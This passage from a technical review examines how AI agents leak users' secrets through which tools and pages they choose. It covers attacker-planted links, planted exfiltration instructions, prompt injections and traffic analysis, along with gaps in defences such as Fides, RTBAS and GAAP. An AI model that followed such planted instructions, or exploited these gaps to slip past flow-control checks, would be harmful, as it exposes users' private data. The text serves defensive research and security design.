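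This raises the possibility that the language model inferred the questions without relying on the agent's choices. A control test replaced those choices with random ones. Using Codex with GPT-5.5, and counting failed trials as zero, the question F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.10 on StackExchange and from 0.80 to 0.09 on the dialogues. These scores were no higher than those from guessing by general topic area alone (0.13 and 0.12), so the agent's choices did carry the information.

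The question scores cover only trials that produced usable choices, which is why Codex's 0.97 is so much higher than the 0.81 in the check. The attacker's link was also already on about 2,600 pages that the agents had visited early in preliminary runs. The results are therefore much better evidence of how much an agent reveals once it encounters such a link than of how often it would encounter one.

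Results also varied a lot by subject. On StackExchange, F1 was 0.93 for finance and 0.63 for technology, and in the dialogues it was 0.89 for health and 0.44 for household matters. For some personas the attacker recovered nothing. The model mattered less than the agent, perhaps because some agents summarise or delegate their research, which hides individual decisions.

The researchers also planted instructions telling the agents to send private data out directly, which succeeded in only 0.38% of trials. The agents were good at refusing to copy out a secret, but that didn't stop the secret from influencing which pages they chose.

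### Did the defences fail?

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four existing defences. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so the model can recognise it as untrusted. Firewalls filters tool inputs and outputs, and Task Shield checks that each tool call helps with the user's task. Fides, designed by Costa and colleagues, labels data and checks the labels before each tool call.

None of them made much difference. The paper's abstract reports a change in F1 of less than 0.03, but its detailed results include several drops of exactly 0.03. Profile F1, for example, fell from 0.80 to 0.77 under all four.

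This makes sense for the first three defences, because a request for a relevant page contains no secret text and helps with the task, so nothing about it should trigger them. The Fides result is harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues label the user's messages public by default, although they allow other labels. If the test had kept that default, the user's question would have counted as public, and the result would not show how Fides treats secrets.

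Instead of keeping the default, Liang and colleagues labeled the user's questions and private context confidential, labeled retrieved content untrusted, and checked outgoing calls against these labels. This makes the result more puzzling, because the confidentiality rule in the Fides paper should have blocked the agent's first web search if websites counted as public. Under that rule, a call may send data only to people allowed to read it, and anything the model writes after reading a confidential message is also confidential.

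Fides only slightly reduced how often the attacker got usable choices, from 94% to 92% of StackExchange trials and from 83% to 77% of dialogue trials. These figures are more informative than F1 here, because F1 might not change at all even if a defence blocked nine attacks in ten and left the tenth unaffected.

The researchers don't state which rule they applied to outgoing calls. It must have been looser than the strict one, and may have treated the web as a permitted destination. The experiment therefore shows that labels do little to prevent the leak if the policy still lets the agent browse on the basis of a secret, but not that the strict rule would fail. The strict rule would probably have stopped the leak by stopping most of the web research. The researchers warn that adapting the defences to their set-up may have changed how well those defences work. Their own countermeasure, Selection-Obfuscated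 Retrieval, which hides the agent's choice among extra page requests, cut F1 to 0.39 for both StackExchange questions and profiles.

### Watching the traffic

An internet provider or a company's network administrator can't usually choose an agent's options, but they can see much more of its traffic. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied an observer who sees the names of the sites an agent visits, the timing and the data sizes, but not the full addresses or the content, which are encrypted. Running the model on one's own computer doesn't hide these visits, because they still cross the network.

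Agents visited about 70 to 140 domains per query, so an observer has a long list of sites from which to infer the prompt. The researchers showed a language model five such lists with the prompts behind them, then asked it to guess the prompt behind a new list. GPT-4 scored the guesses from 0 to 1. In the main test of 20 prompts, they scored 0.77 for the kind of task, 0.74 for the kind of source, and 0.52 for the subject. An observer might therefore learn that somebody was comparing treatments without learning which ones. With full addresses, the score for the subject rose to 0.62. Adding timing to the site names did not consistently improve the guesses.

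An observer who saw only a fifth of the domains still scored 0.73 at inferring the kind of task. Most visits evidently repeated information that other visits had already revealed, so one can't estimate the leak by adding up the visits' capacities.

Jeong and colleagues simulated a week of browsing by invented people with 32 recorded traits each, to see how much more an observer could learn over time. From three sessions, the observer could typically infer 6 to 10 traits with a similarity score above 0.7. From seven sessions, it could typically infer 12 to 14, and 19 in the best cases. However, the researchers had worked five of each person's traits into the prompts. Some of the high scores may also reflect easy guesses. Veteran status scored 0.90, but in most populations an observer could do well by always answering "no".

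*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the encrypted connection between a user and an agent in the cloud. A web search, an image and a piece of code each produce a different pattern of packets. From these patterns, a system called AgentPrint identified the kind of activity an agent was performing with 94.1% accuracy, and which of 50 agents it was with an F1 score of 0.866. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that similar leakage persisted across changes in how the systems ran and how the observer watched them.

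Zhang and colleagues then inferred which of 12 occupational groups people belonged to from the agents they chose. The right group was among the system's top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are useful, and for 58.9% across all jobs. The rate for 49 real people was 69.1%. Picking three groups at random would succeed 25% of the time. This part of the leak comes mostly from the user's choice of agent. The agent's own actions are used only in the first step, to recognise what the agent is doing.

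These passive methods did less well when Liang and colleagues adapted them to their own data in the SNOOP study. The site-list method scored an F1 of 0.73 for broad topic groups on StackExchange but 0.08 in the dialogues. AgentPrint's accuracy was 43% on StackExchange and 16% in the dialogues. These figures aren't directly comparable with SNOOP's because the methods recover different things.

The risk looks even smaller when the observer's inferences are compared with plain guessing. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, created 1,000 artificial user profiles and 4,000 agent runs with real tools from 25 servers. The observer could see the tool calls but not the conversation. Four language models inferred the users' attributes correctly 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% for guesses based on what is common. Most of the evidence came from the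 arguments and results of the calls, so explicit flows may account for part of this modest gain. Linking several sessions from the same user improved the inference.

### Calls that the agent throws away

Some agents save time by making tool calls before they know whether they'll need the results. If a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early, the agent might search for tenancy law, available apartments and loan rates all at once, then use only the first result. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) call the discarded requests "ghost calls" in their paper *Ghost Tool Calls*. The user never sees these requests, but the companies that received them may conclude that the user is short of money.

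For noninterference, the trace must include every call the agent sent, even those whose results it ignored. Two secrets could lead to the same final sequence of useful calls but different ignored calls along the way. When the agent abandons a line of work, it can undo changes to its own files, but it can't take back a request that a website operator has already received.

To measure the extra leak, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote 30 tasks, each with a sensitive label for an adversary to identify, and kept the useful calls fixed. The adversary, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the label 44% of the time from the useful calls alone and 97% of the time when it also saw the ghost calls. When a real model planned the calls for the same tasks, the adversary's success rate with ghost calls was 49%. In a larger test with 150 possible labels, it was about 10%, compared with less than 1% by chance. The size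 of the leak depends on the task, and the 97% comes from a test designed to isolate the effect.

Much of this leak was explicit. In a small test with nine tasks, the adversary identified all nine labels from tool names and arguments, five from tool names and destinations, and three from tool names alone. The prototype had only five tools, so a tool name could carry at most 2.3 bits. An observer who saw only network details such as the host, size and timing did no better than chance. But if each sensitive topic had its own tool or server, the tool name or destination would reveal the topic.

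Deleting sensitive text from the record after the call had gone out made no difference, leaving the adversary at 97%. Allowing only calls that read data had the same result, since a search can reveal information without changing any data. Replacing sensitive arguments with generic ones before sending reduced the figure to 53%, and answering the speculative calls from a local substitute reduced it to 42%.

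Mohammadi and colleagues also built a control, modelled on Fides, that tracked labels on individual fields and checked where each field could go. In the 150-label test, the adversary succeeded 13.1% of the time against this control and 10.4% of the time with no control, a difference within the margin of error. The control let sensitive topics through whenever the destination was on its permitted list.

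## Why do taint-tracking agents leave the choice of action open?

Taint tracking keeps labels attached to data as an agent copies, combines and sends it. Many agents that use it check only the labels on the data in a tool call, not how secret the information behind the decision to make the call was.

Fides, the Microsoft system that hardly reduced the leak in the SNOOP experiment, is the best example of how this happens. Costa and colleagues published its algorithms and policies and a formal definition of its guarantee, so readers can work out which leaks it should stop.

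### How Fides labels a tool call

Fides keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the planning model has read. The user's request and the developer's instructions are public and trusted by default, so the context label starts at public and trusted. Each call then goes through five steps:

1. A tool returns a result, in which every field can have its own label. If a field is more secret or less trusted than the context, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context label doesn't change.
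2. The model asks for another tool call. Fides gives the choice of tool the label of the context in which the model made it.
3. Fides labels each argument separately. Text that the model wrote itself gets the context label. If the model named a variable, Fides fills in the stored value and uses the label stored with it.
4. A policy engine compares these labels with the rules for that tool. The engine is ordinary code, so a malicious email can't persuade it to make an exception.
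5. If the call goes ahead, its result gets the join of the labels on the tool choice, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Whatever the tool writes gets the same label.

When the medical assistant calls `read_letter()`, the planning model receives only a name such as `#letter`. It can pass `#letter` to another tool without reading the letter. It can also send a question about the letter to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and Fides puts the answer in a new secret variable. If the planning model needs the condition to choose its next action, it calls `inspect`, which puts the letter's text into the conversation and raises the context label to secret.

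Hiding the letter therefore prevents many implicit flows, because the model can't base a decision on text it hasn't seen. But the model may still see the structure of the data, such as the length of a list. In one run that Costa and colleagues published, a user asks the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Fides hides the channel names and the messages, but the model can count the variables in each list. It sees that one list is empty and adds Alice to that channel without inspecting anything. If the message counts were secret, Alice's new membership would reveal something about them. An administrator could prevent this by labeling each whole list secret, since Fides would then store it in a single variable.

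The check in step 4 can enforce many rules. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- The agent may send an argument through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read that argument.

The integrity rule covers the choice of tool. The confidentiality rule covers only the arguments.

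### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of checking can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues defined in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016). Let a store *d* hold all the data that tools can read or change, including things outsiders can see, such as a website's log. Write *d₁* ≈ *d₂* if two stores agree on everything public. The steps the agent takes in a run have some combined effect *g* on the store. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if

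> for every full or partial run from *d₁* with effect *g*, and every *d₂* ≈ *d₁*: *g*(*d₁*) ≈ *g*(*d₂*).

One can test this by replaying the steps from a single run with a different secret and checking whether anything public changes. A test for noninterference would instead restart the agent with the different secret and let it choose its steps again.

The assistant that visits the health website's front page for conditions B, C and D but not for A satisfies explicit secrecy. If the letter names B, the assistant reads it and opens the front page, which adds one visit to the site's log. Replaying those steps with a letter that names A also adds one visit, so this run passes the test. If the letter names A, the assistant never contacts the site, and replaying that run with any other letter also leaves the log unchanged, so it passes too. But the site's operator can still tell a letter that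 names B from one that names A, because only the first leads to a visit.

Costa and colleagues also state the property in terms of an observer's knowledge. Given the steps the agent took, the set of initial stores that fit what the observer has seen must never shrink. In the example, all four letters fit a log with one visit if we take the visit as given, but an operator who asks why the assistant made the visit can rule out A.

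Read literally, the definition is even weaker than this, because the paper's appendix computes the effect of a call with the exact arguments from that run. Suppose the model inspects a letter that names A and then writes "the patient has A" in a message to a stranger. Replaying those steps with a letter that names B sends "the patient has A" again, so nothing public changes and the agent passes. An agent fails only if a tool copies secret data to a public place within a single call. Fides is stricter because it labels the message secret if the model wrote it in a secret context. Treating the conversation as part of the store would bring the definition closer to what Fides checks.

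### Which choices get past the check

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that implicit flows remain, and mention the order of tool calls as an example. They don't go through the other cases, but we can derive them by applying their labeling steps and confidentiality rule to the medical assistant. We assume that the model has inspected the letter, so the context is secret, and that the website counts as a public channel.

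| Call | Labels on the arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `send(#letter)` | secret | blocked |
| `open_page(1)` | secret | blocked |
| `open_front_page()` | no arguments | allowed |
| `download_leaflet()` | no arguments | allowed |
| `open_url(#link_1)`, with a link stored earlier | public | allowed |
| `send_message(clinic, #leaflet)` | clinic secret, leaflet public | depends on the policy |

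Fides handles `open_page(1)` better than a tracker that treats the 1 as a public constant, because the model writes the 1 after reading the letter. The pseudocode for variables doesn't specify how to label such text, but the main loop gives the model's whole response, including the 1, the context label. So Fides blocks the assistant that goes straight to the right page, provided the model writes the page number itself.

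The confidentiality rule has nothing to check in a call without arguments. The assistant can therefore reveal information by visiting a page or not, by viewing rather than downloading, or by how many times it repeats a call. Whether Fides blocks a visit depends largely on how the developer designed the tools. If the only way to browse is `open_url(address)` and the model writes the address, Fides blocks even a visit to the front page, but it allows the same visit if the developer adds `open_front_page()`.

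A stored link is worse because it can reveal the whole condition. Suppose the assistant fetches the site's list of four pages before it reads the letter. The list is public but comes from an untrusted website, so Fides stores each link in a variable with a public confidentiality label. The model then inspects the letter and picks the link that matches. Fides replaces the variable's name with the stored link and its stored label, which doesn't reflect the letter's influence on the choice. The operator sees which of the four pages was requested and learns the condition. Denning and Denning's rule for arrays avoids this kind of leak by accounting for the secrecy of the index. Fides could do the same by joining the variable's label with the label of the response that named it.

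The integrity rule might stop the request by accident, because the link is untrusted. But the rule applies only if someone has classed opening a page as a consequential action, and the version that Costa and colleagues tested does not check the labels on arguments.

The choice of recipient works in a similar way. The confidentiality rule uses the recipients of a message to decide who can read the channel. If the rule treats only the message as information being sent, the assistant can send a public leaflet to the clinic for A or to the clinic for B, and the clinic that gets it may be able to guess why. If the rule also checks the recipient's name as an argument, it will block the message, because the model wrote that name in a secret context.

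Fides already has the label it needs to block these calls. It labels the choice of tool in step 2 and carries that label into the result in step 5, but the confidentiality rule doesn't use it. If the rule did, Fides would block the front-page visit for B, C and D, so the site would receive no visit for any of the four letters.

### Why stop at explicit secrecy?

Costa and colleagues reject noninterference because they think it would stop agents from doing useful work. They say it would essentially ban any call that may write public data after any call that may read secret data. An assistant that had opened one confidential letter could no longer contact a public website, even to check the weather. They also point out that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, and web browsers enforce something weaker than noninterference for the same reason.

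This is a good argument about an agent whose model reads every result, but it overstates how much a strict rule would restrict Fides, which can keep the letter in a variable. As long as the model hasn't inspected the letter and can't see anything revealing about its shape, the letter can't affect which tools the model calls. A strict rule could therefore allow public calls until the model inspects secret data, instead of blocking them as soon as a tool reads that data.

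Costa and colleagues accept a similar restriction for integrity. Once the model has read an untrusted web page, the integrity rule stops it from making a bank transfer, whatever the arguments are. This comes close to noninterference for consequential actions, because untrusted text can't cause one, though it can still prevent one by making the context untrusted. They don't claim noninterference as a theorem here or explain why the two rules differ, but the difference makes sense. An attacker who can choose which tool runs may be able to do all the damage with that choice, for example by deleting a file, whereas a single call usually reveals only a little about a secret that influenced the choice of tool.

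The integrity rule stops agents from completing many tasks they could otherwise do. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, a basic agent that showed the model every result completed 93% of the Slack tasks without checks and 20% with them. Fides completed 64% without checks and 48% with them. This suggests that hiding data in variables, as Fides does, recovers a good part of the tasks lost to the rule, and it might do the same for a stricter confidentiality rule.

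AgentDojo is a much weaker test of how well Fides protects secrets. Its attacks are prompt injections, in which somebody plants instructions for the agent in an email or web page. These succeeded 152 times against the basic agent, and none succeeded when the researchers enforced the policies. But in these tests Fides created variables only for untrusted data. Of the 27 tools with a policy, 21 had only an integrity check, including the tool that posts a web page. Five others, including the email tool, could send data to people not allowed to read it if the context was trusted. Only the tool that adds people to a calendar event always checked both integrity and whether the recipients were allowed to read the data.

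Security researchers call the exception for trusted contexts robust declassification. It rests on the assumption that if no untrusted text has reached the model, any disclosure is intentional. That assumption makes sense when the threat is an attacker manipulating the agent. But if the medical assistant receives the letter from a trusted hospital, the exception doesn't prevent the leak, because the assistant reveals the condition without being manipulated. The exception would even allow the assistant to send the full letter.

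Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company has since built these ideas into the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI and the agent-building toolkit Microsoft Agent Framework. Its sample policy for posting in a chat channel has the same exception. In an untrusted context, the policy compares the channel's members with the people allowed to read the message, and prompts the user if they don't match. It doesn't check how secret the choice of channel was.

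For tools that only read data from the open internet, Microsoft also suggests a simpler rule: allow the call if all its arguments are public. A call with no arguments always meets that condition. But one of Microsoft's examples does cover the decision to make a call. If an agent has read both an untrusted issue in a public code repository and a file in a private one, the policy stops it from posting anything in public. This rule depends on the context label, so it applies whatever the post contains. It wouldn't apply to an agent that had read only private repositories, because Microsoft labels their contents trusted.

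### How other agents compare

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one label for the whole tool call, including the choice of tool. A separate component estimates which parts of the conversation the model needs for its next step, and the system joins only the labels of those parts. If the combined label is too secret or too untrusted for the tool, the system asks the user to confirm the call. A call to `open_front_page()` is therefore checked even though it has no arguments.

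*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called GAAP. The agent writes a program, and before running it, GAAP traces private data to the inputs of each external call. If a call would share a private item with a new recipient, GAAP prompts the user and stores the answer. According to the paper, GAAP guarantees that an attacker who controls the model and some of the external services learns no private data that the user hasn't agreed to share.

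The analysis may not deliver that. In one example program, a quarantined model reads a report and decides whether it is complete. If it is, the program emails the report, so GAAP has private data to check in the email. Suppose the program instead sent only the words "The report is ready". If the analysis looks only at inputs, as its description suggests, it would find nothing private, but the recipient would still learn that the report was complete. A static checker with a pc label could find this leak because the `if` is in the code.

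GAAP does track decisions in one situation. If a program passes private data back to the main model to write the next program, GAAP taints every call in the new program with that data. Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with three attacks that told the agent to put a social security or phone number where it didn't belong, and GAAP blocked all of them. None of these attacks was designed to leak information through the choice of action.

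Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested an attack that leaks information through an agent's choice of actions. The attacker shares a page that mixes true and false facts about a person's health and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent deletes the false entries and writes nothing confidential, but the attacker learns that the remaining entries are true. Their defence, FlowSeal, intercepts calls that write or share data. If the user hasn't already approved or blocked the destination, a separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records. In tests on an agent using real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage from this attack was 0% with FlowSeal, compared with 34.7% under an earlier defence.

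So a language model can recognise at least some implicit flows if it sees both the secret and the agent's edits. However, FlowSeal allows calls that read data and only labels the results. If it classed a page request as a read, the medical assistant could request any page. The confidentiality theorem covers written content that derives from a protected record, and it holds only if the checking model makes no mistakes. Shim and colleagues also say that Fides leaves enforcement to the language model, but the published algorithm for Fides handles enforcement in ordinary code.

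The simplest design is SAMOS, from a master's thesis by Ntousakis (2026), *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*. All tool calls pass through a gateway, which keeps one label for the whole session. Each tool has a label for what it reads and another for where it writes. Once the agent has used a tool that reads confidential data, a policy can stop it from using any tool that writes to a public place.

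| System | Tracks arguments | Tracks the decision to call | Stated guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fides | yes, one label each | computes the label, but basic policies use it only for integrity | explicit secrecy |
| RTBAS | together with the rest of the call | yes, with an estimated label | private data goes out only if the user confirms or the agreed policy allows it |
| GAAP | yes | only after private data goes back to the model that writes the programs | outsiders learn only private data the user has agreed to share |
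| FlowSeal | checks written content against protected records | no separate check | no unauthorised writing of content derived from protected records, unless the checking model errs |
| SAMOS | no | yes, with one label per session | no formal guarantee |

SAMOS has the crudest labels, but it could stop the medical assistant from opening the front page, which the basic Fides rule allows. SAMOS can't distinguish harmless arguments from secret ones, so it has to treat the whole call as secret. Fides labels arguments separately so that the agent can keep sending harmless data, but this also allows leaks through stored links and calls without arguments. SAMOS's simpler labels stop a lot of legitimate work. In the one case study, the gateway won't let the agent open a private repository after reading an issue in a public one. This blocks the attack, but it would also block a user who needed both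 repositories.

### Guessing which inputs mattered

If an agent joins the labels of everything it has read, one secret email makes every later call secret, which is a severe form of label creep. RTBAS tries to avoid this by estimating which earlier text matters for the next call.

Zhong and colleagues built two versions of this component, which they call a screener. In the first, a language model reads the conversation, divided into numbered regions, and lists the ones it classifies as relevant. In the second, the agent drafts its next message, and a smaller model is used to measure how strongly each region influenced the draft. A small neural network then uses these measurements to classify each region as relevant or not, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

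RTBAS then joins the labels of the relevant regions and, before the model chooses its next call, removes everything with a more restrictive label from the conversation. If the screener decides that the letter doesn't matter, the model doesn't see it when choosing the call, so a mistake by the screener is more likely to spoil the task than to reveal the diagnosis. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes can't compromise security.

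That is right about the removed text, but the screener reads the whole conversation, including the letter, so its decision can depend on what the letter says. Suppose the screener judges the letter relevant when it names B, C or D, which the assistant would have to look up, but not when it names A. If the letter names A, RTBAS removes the letter and labels the next step public. The model receives only a request for health information and opens the front page. If the letter names B, the label is secret, so RTBAS asks the user, who refuses. The operator therefore gets a visit only when the letter names A.

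With two labels, each decision by the screener can leak at most one bit, because the model sees nothing secret when it makes its public calls. But an agent makes many calls, and the letter contains only two bits. Ordinary programs whose labels change during a run can leak for the same reason.

The screeners also make a lot of mistakes. In 37 test cases about shopping, flights and payments, Zhong and colleagues labeled by hand which kinds of private data each call used. The language-model screener matched these labels exactly for 70% of calls, and the attention-based one for 57%. Joining everything, which assumes that every call used all the private data in the conversation, also matched for 57%.

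Asking the user about every call led to unnecessary questions in 30% of cases, compared with 16% for the attention-based screener and 8% for the language-model screener. But both screeners failed to ask in 11% of cases where they should have. In those cases RTBAS usually hides data that the task needs, so the result is a failed booking rather than a leak.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed another way to lower labels in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). Their method looks for a subset of the inputs that produces a similar response to the full set, then uses the subset's response and lower label. It has a similar weakness, because whether the response gets a public label depends on how much leaving out the secret would have changed it, and that can depend on the secret.

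Both methods at least generate the final response without the inputs they exclude. An agent that lowered the label but left the letter in the conversation would lack that protection. If the agent wrongly judged the letter irrelevant, the model could still request page 2 because the letter named B, and the request would carry a public label.

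## Can an agent be held to full noninterference?

One rule bars an agent from making public calls after it has read a secret, so its later choices can't reveal that secret. This rule is easy to enforce and comes close to full noninterference, but it forbids a lot of harmless work. A more precise method labels the model's conversation and tracks every decision that depends on it. Researchers have proved that this method enforces noninterference, but only for runs that finish.

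### No public call after a secret read

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor that enforces a rule of this kind. The monitor starts in a state that means "no file read yet" and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

For an agent with a trace t₁, …, tₙ, the rule is:

> for all i < j: if tᵢ reads secret data, then tⱼ is not publicly visible.

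After the medical assistant reads the letter, it may still save a note in the user's private files, but it may not contact the health website. So the rule blocks `send(letter)` as well as access to the front page, the leaflet and the four numbered pages.

This covers implicit flows because, with a deterministic model, the site's operator sees the same requests in any two runs that have the same public inputs but different letters. Until the assistant reads the letter, its conversation is the same in both runs, so the model makes the same calls. Afterwards it makes no calls that the operator can see. If the model behaves randomly, the same argument shows that the requests have the same probabilities in both runs.

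The monitor needs to watch only one run, whereas noninterference compares several. Schneider shows that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can't enforce noninterference exactly, so it has to enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference. One reason is that stopping runs can create a leak. Suppose a program may print any number from 1 to 100, whatever the secret is. If a monitor stopped every run in which the number differed from the secret, each remaining run would have been acceptable before, but the number would now reveal the secret.

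The stricter rule also stops runs that leak nothing. An assistant that has read the letter can't check the weather, which is why Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for Fides. An assistant that backs up private files can't then post a fixed notice that the backup has finished. In both cases the call would have been the same whatever the letter or files contained.

Some of these tasks can be done in a different order. The assistant can check the weather first, or download all four health pages before reading the letter. But the backup notice has to come after the backup.

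Several recent systems let developers write rules about the order of an agent's calls. In *APPA* (2026), a call can have the condition `no_prior(k)`, which holds if event k hasn't happened yet. Once k happens, the agent can't make the condition true again, because events are never removed from the history. Only a registered authority can waive the condition, for one call at a time. A waiver makes the rule less restrictive, but it allows a call that a secret may have influenced.

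Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces such rules while the model is writing its call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. For the secrecy rule, this makes no difference to an outside observer, because the observer stops seeing calls either way. *SPA* (2026) describes the version for more than two labels, which checks each call against the context label.

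### What the silence reveals

An observer may notice when an agent suddenly goes quiet. If the agent used only public information to decide to read the secret, the observer learns nothing new, because anyone with that information could have predicted the silence. But if the decision depended on another secret that the monitor didn't count, the silence reveals something about that secret.

Suppose the assistant checks a public transport website every morning. One day the user first asks whether any test results have arrived, so the assistant opens the letter, and the monitor then blocks the visit. The site's operator doesn't learn the diagnosis, but can guess that the user asked about something confidential. The monitor allowed this leak because it treated the user's request as public, as Fides does by default. If it always treated requests as secret, it would block the visit every morning,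 and the operator couldn't infer anything about the request from a missing visit.

A similar leak occurs if labels depend on content. Suppose the assistant always opens the newest email before it visits the transport site. The monitor labels newsletters public and hospital letters secret, and it blocks the visit if the assistant has read a secret email. A missing visit then reveals that the newest email was secret. The assistant opens that email whatever it contains, so the leak comes from the label. Labeling the whole inbox secret in advance would prevent the leak, but it would also block the visit when the newest email is a newsletter.

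### Labels on the conversation

The order rule treats everything an agent does after a secret read as suspect. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, work out a finer rule. They start from the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built entirely from functions, which researchers often use to prove things about larger languages. They add labels and three operations for conversing with a model:

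| Operation | Effect | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `@e` | sends the value of `e` to the model and returns its reply as data or code | the conversation and the reply get the join of the conversation's old label and the prompt's label |
| `fork e` | runs `e` on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy | the result keeps its label, and the original conversation keeps its own |
| `clear` | empties the conversation | the conversation's label drops to the pc label |

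A public value can contain secret parts, such as a public patient record with one secret field. Before sending a value to the model, the calculus replaces any part whose label is too high with an empty value. The model can therefore use the rest of the record without making its conversation secret.

The pc label works much as it does in ordinary programs. When a program runs a function that has a secret label, the pc label rises to secret until the function finishes. Conditionals are built from functions, so branching on a secret value also raises the pc label. Running code that the model wrote after reading a secret raises it too, because the model's reply carries the conversation's label.

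This is enough to catch the calls that the basic Fides rule lets through. If the model reads the letter and then calls `open_front_page()`, there are no arguments to check, but the call runs with a secret pc label. Any value produced there is secret too, even an empty one, so a check inside the browsing tool can refuse the call. A link that the assistant stored earlier also becomes secret when the model picks it based on the letter. Garby and colleagues point out that one small change to their rules, leaving the function's label out of the pc label, would make the whole system ignore control flow.

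The assistant can avoid most of these restrictions by keeping the letter out of its main conversation:

```
answer := fork { clear; @("Which condition does this name? " + letter) }
```

The `answer` is secret, but the main conversation keeps its label, so the model can still check the weather, which the order rule would forbid. This is essentially the quarantined model from Fides. *APPA* similarly lets the agent make a restricting call in a child process, so that the restriction applies to the child. None of this lets the assistant use `answer` to decide which public page to open.

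### A secret that decides whether to ask

The conversation needs one more rule, because a program can change it in one branch and leave it alone in the other. Garby and colleagues show this with a program along these lines:

```
1  @"Remember that x is false"
2  if secret then @"Change x to true"
3  output(@"What is x?")
```

Suppose the system only raised the conversation's label whenever a program sent a prompt from a secret branch. If `secret` is true, line 2 makes the conversation secret, so the final reply is also secret. If `secret` is false, line 2 sends nothing, so the conversation stays public and the program may publish the reply "false", which reveals the secret to the reader.

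With `fork`, one can extend this program so that it publishes the secret in both cases:

```
1  @"Remember that x and y are false"
2  t := fork {
3      if secret then @"Change x to true"
4      @"What is x?"
5  }
6  if t = false then @"Change y to true"
7  output(@"What is y?")
```

| After line | Run with secret = true | Run with secret = false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | t = true (secret), conversation public | t = false (public), conversation public |
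| 6 | no prompt sent, y stays false | prompt sent, y becomes true |
| 7 | outputs false | outputs true |

The output is always the opposite of the secret, and the system labels it public in both cases. This is the two-conditional program from ordinary information-flow control, with the model's memory in place of a variable.

The calculus therefore applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to the conversation. A program may send a prompt only if the conversation's label is at least as high as the pc label. When `secret` is true, the program stops at line 3. Ordinary values don't need this rule, because the result of a secret conditional gets a secret label whichever branch runs. The conversation is the only thing in the calculus that a program can change in place.

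A programmer can avoid the stop as with an ordinary variable, by raising the label in both runs. Here, the program would send a prompt with a secret label just before line 3. The value of `t` is then always secret, so the program can no longer use it on line 6 to decide whether to prompt the model in the public conversation.

### The guarantee, with and without randomness

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Garby and colleagues assume that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation. They call two programs indistinguishable at level k, written ~ₖ, if they differ only inside parts that an observer at level k isn't allowed to read. The theorem is:

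> if e₀ ~ₖ e₁, and both finish, with conversations C₀ and C₁ and results V₀ and V₁, then C₀ ~ₖ C₁ and V₀ ~ₖ V₁.

The theorem doesn't assume that the model behaves sensibly or honestly, so it still applies if the model follows instructions that somebody has planted in a web page. A defence that relies on a second model to recognise leaks, such as FlowSeal, can't offer this guarantee.

A later version, from July 2026, allows random replies. Garby and colleagues proved its theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also wrote the calculus's interpreter in Lean and proved that it produces each result with the probability the theory assigns, provided the probabilities of the model's replies add up to 1.

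Let P(o) be the probability that a run with one secret finishes with the visible result o, and P′(o) the same probability for another secret. The new condition amounts to:

> Σₒ max(P(o), P′(o)) ≤ 1

If every run finishes, P and P′ each add up to 1, so the condition can hold only if they are identical. This is ordinary probabilistic noninterference. If some runs don't finish, P and P′ may differ. Let f and f′ be the probabilities of not finishing. Since |a − b| = 2 max(a, b) − a − b, the condition gives

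> ½ Σₒ |P(o) − P′(o)| ≤ (f + f′)/2

The left side is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. So if 1% of runs fail to finish for each secret, the two distributions can differ by at most 0.01.

The bound is much less comforting when runs often fail. This program meets the condition:

```
guess := @"Pick A, B, C or D at random"
if guess ≠ condition then loop forever
output(guess)
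```

If the model picks each letter equally often, the program finishes in a quarter of runs, and in those runs it always publishes the right condition. The average leakage is 0.5 bits, because three quarters of the runs reveal nothing. But an observer who sees a result knows the diagnosis, and if somebody restarts the agent each time it hangs, there is a 94% chance that it publishes the diagnosis within ten attempts. With a deterministic model, a single run of such a program could reveal only whether it finished.

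### Testing a label can leak

A program has to look at labels to enforce a policy. An email tool, for example, may need to check that a message isn't secret before sending it. The first version of the calculus has a test `k?e`, which returns true if the label of `e` is no higher than k. The result gets only the pc label, however secret or untrusted `e` is. Garby and colleagues chose this because a check on untrusted data would otherwise give an untrusted result, which shouldn't be used to make a security decision.

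This is safe with two labels but can leak with three. Let L ⊑ M ⊑ H, where L is public, M is for hospital staff and H is for the patient's own doctor. Compare two values:

| Value | Its full label | Answer to `M?` | Label of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M : true | M | true | L |
| M : (H : false) | M ⊔ H = H | false | L |

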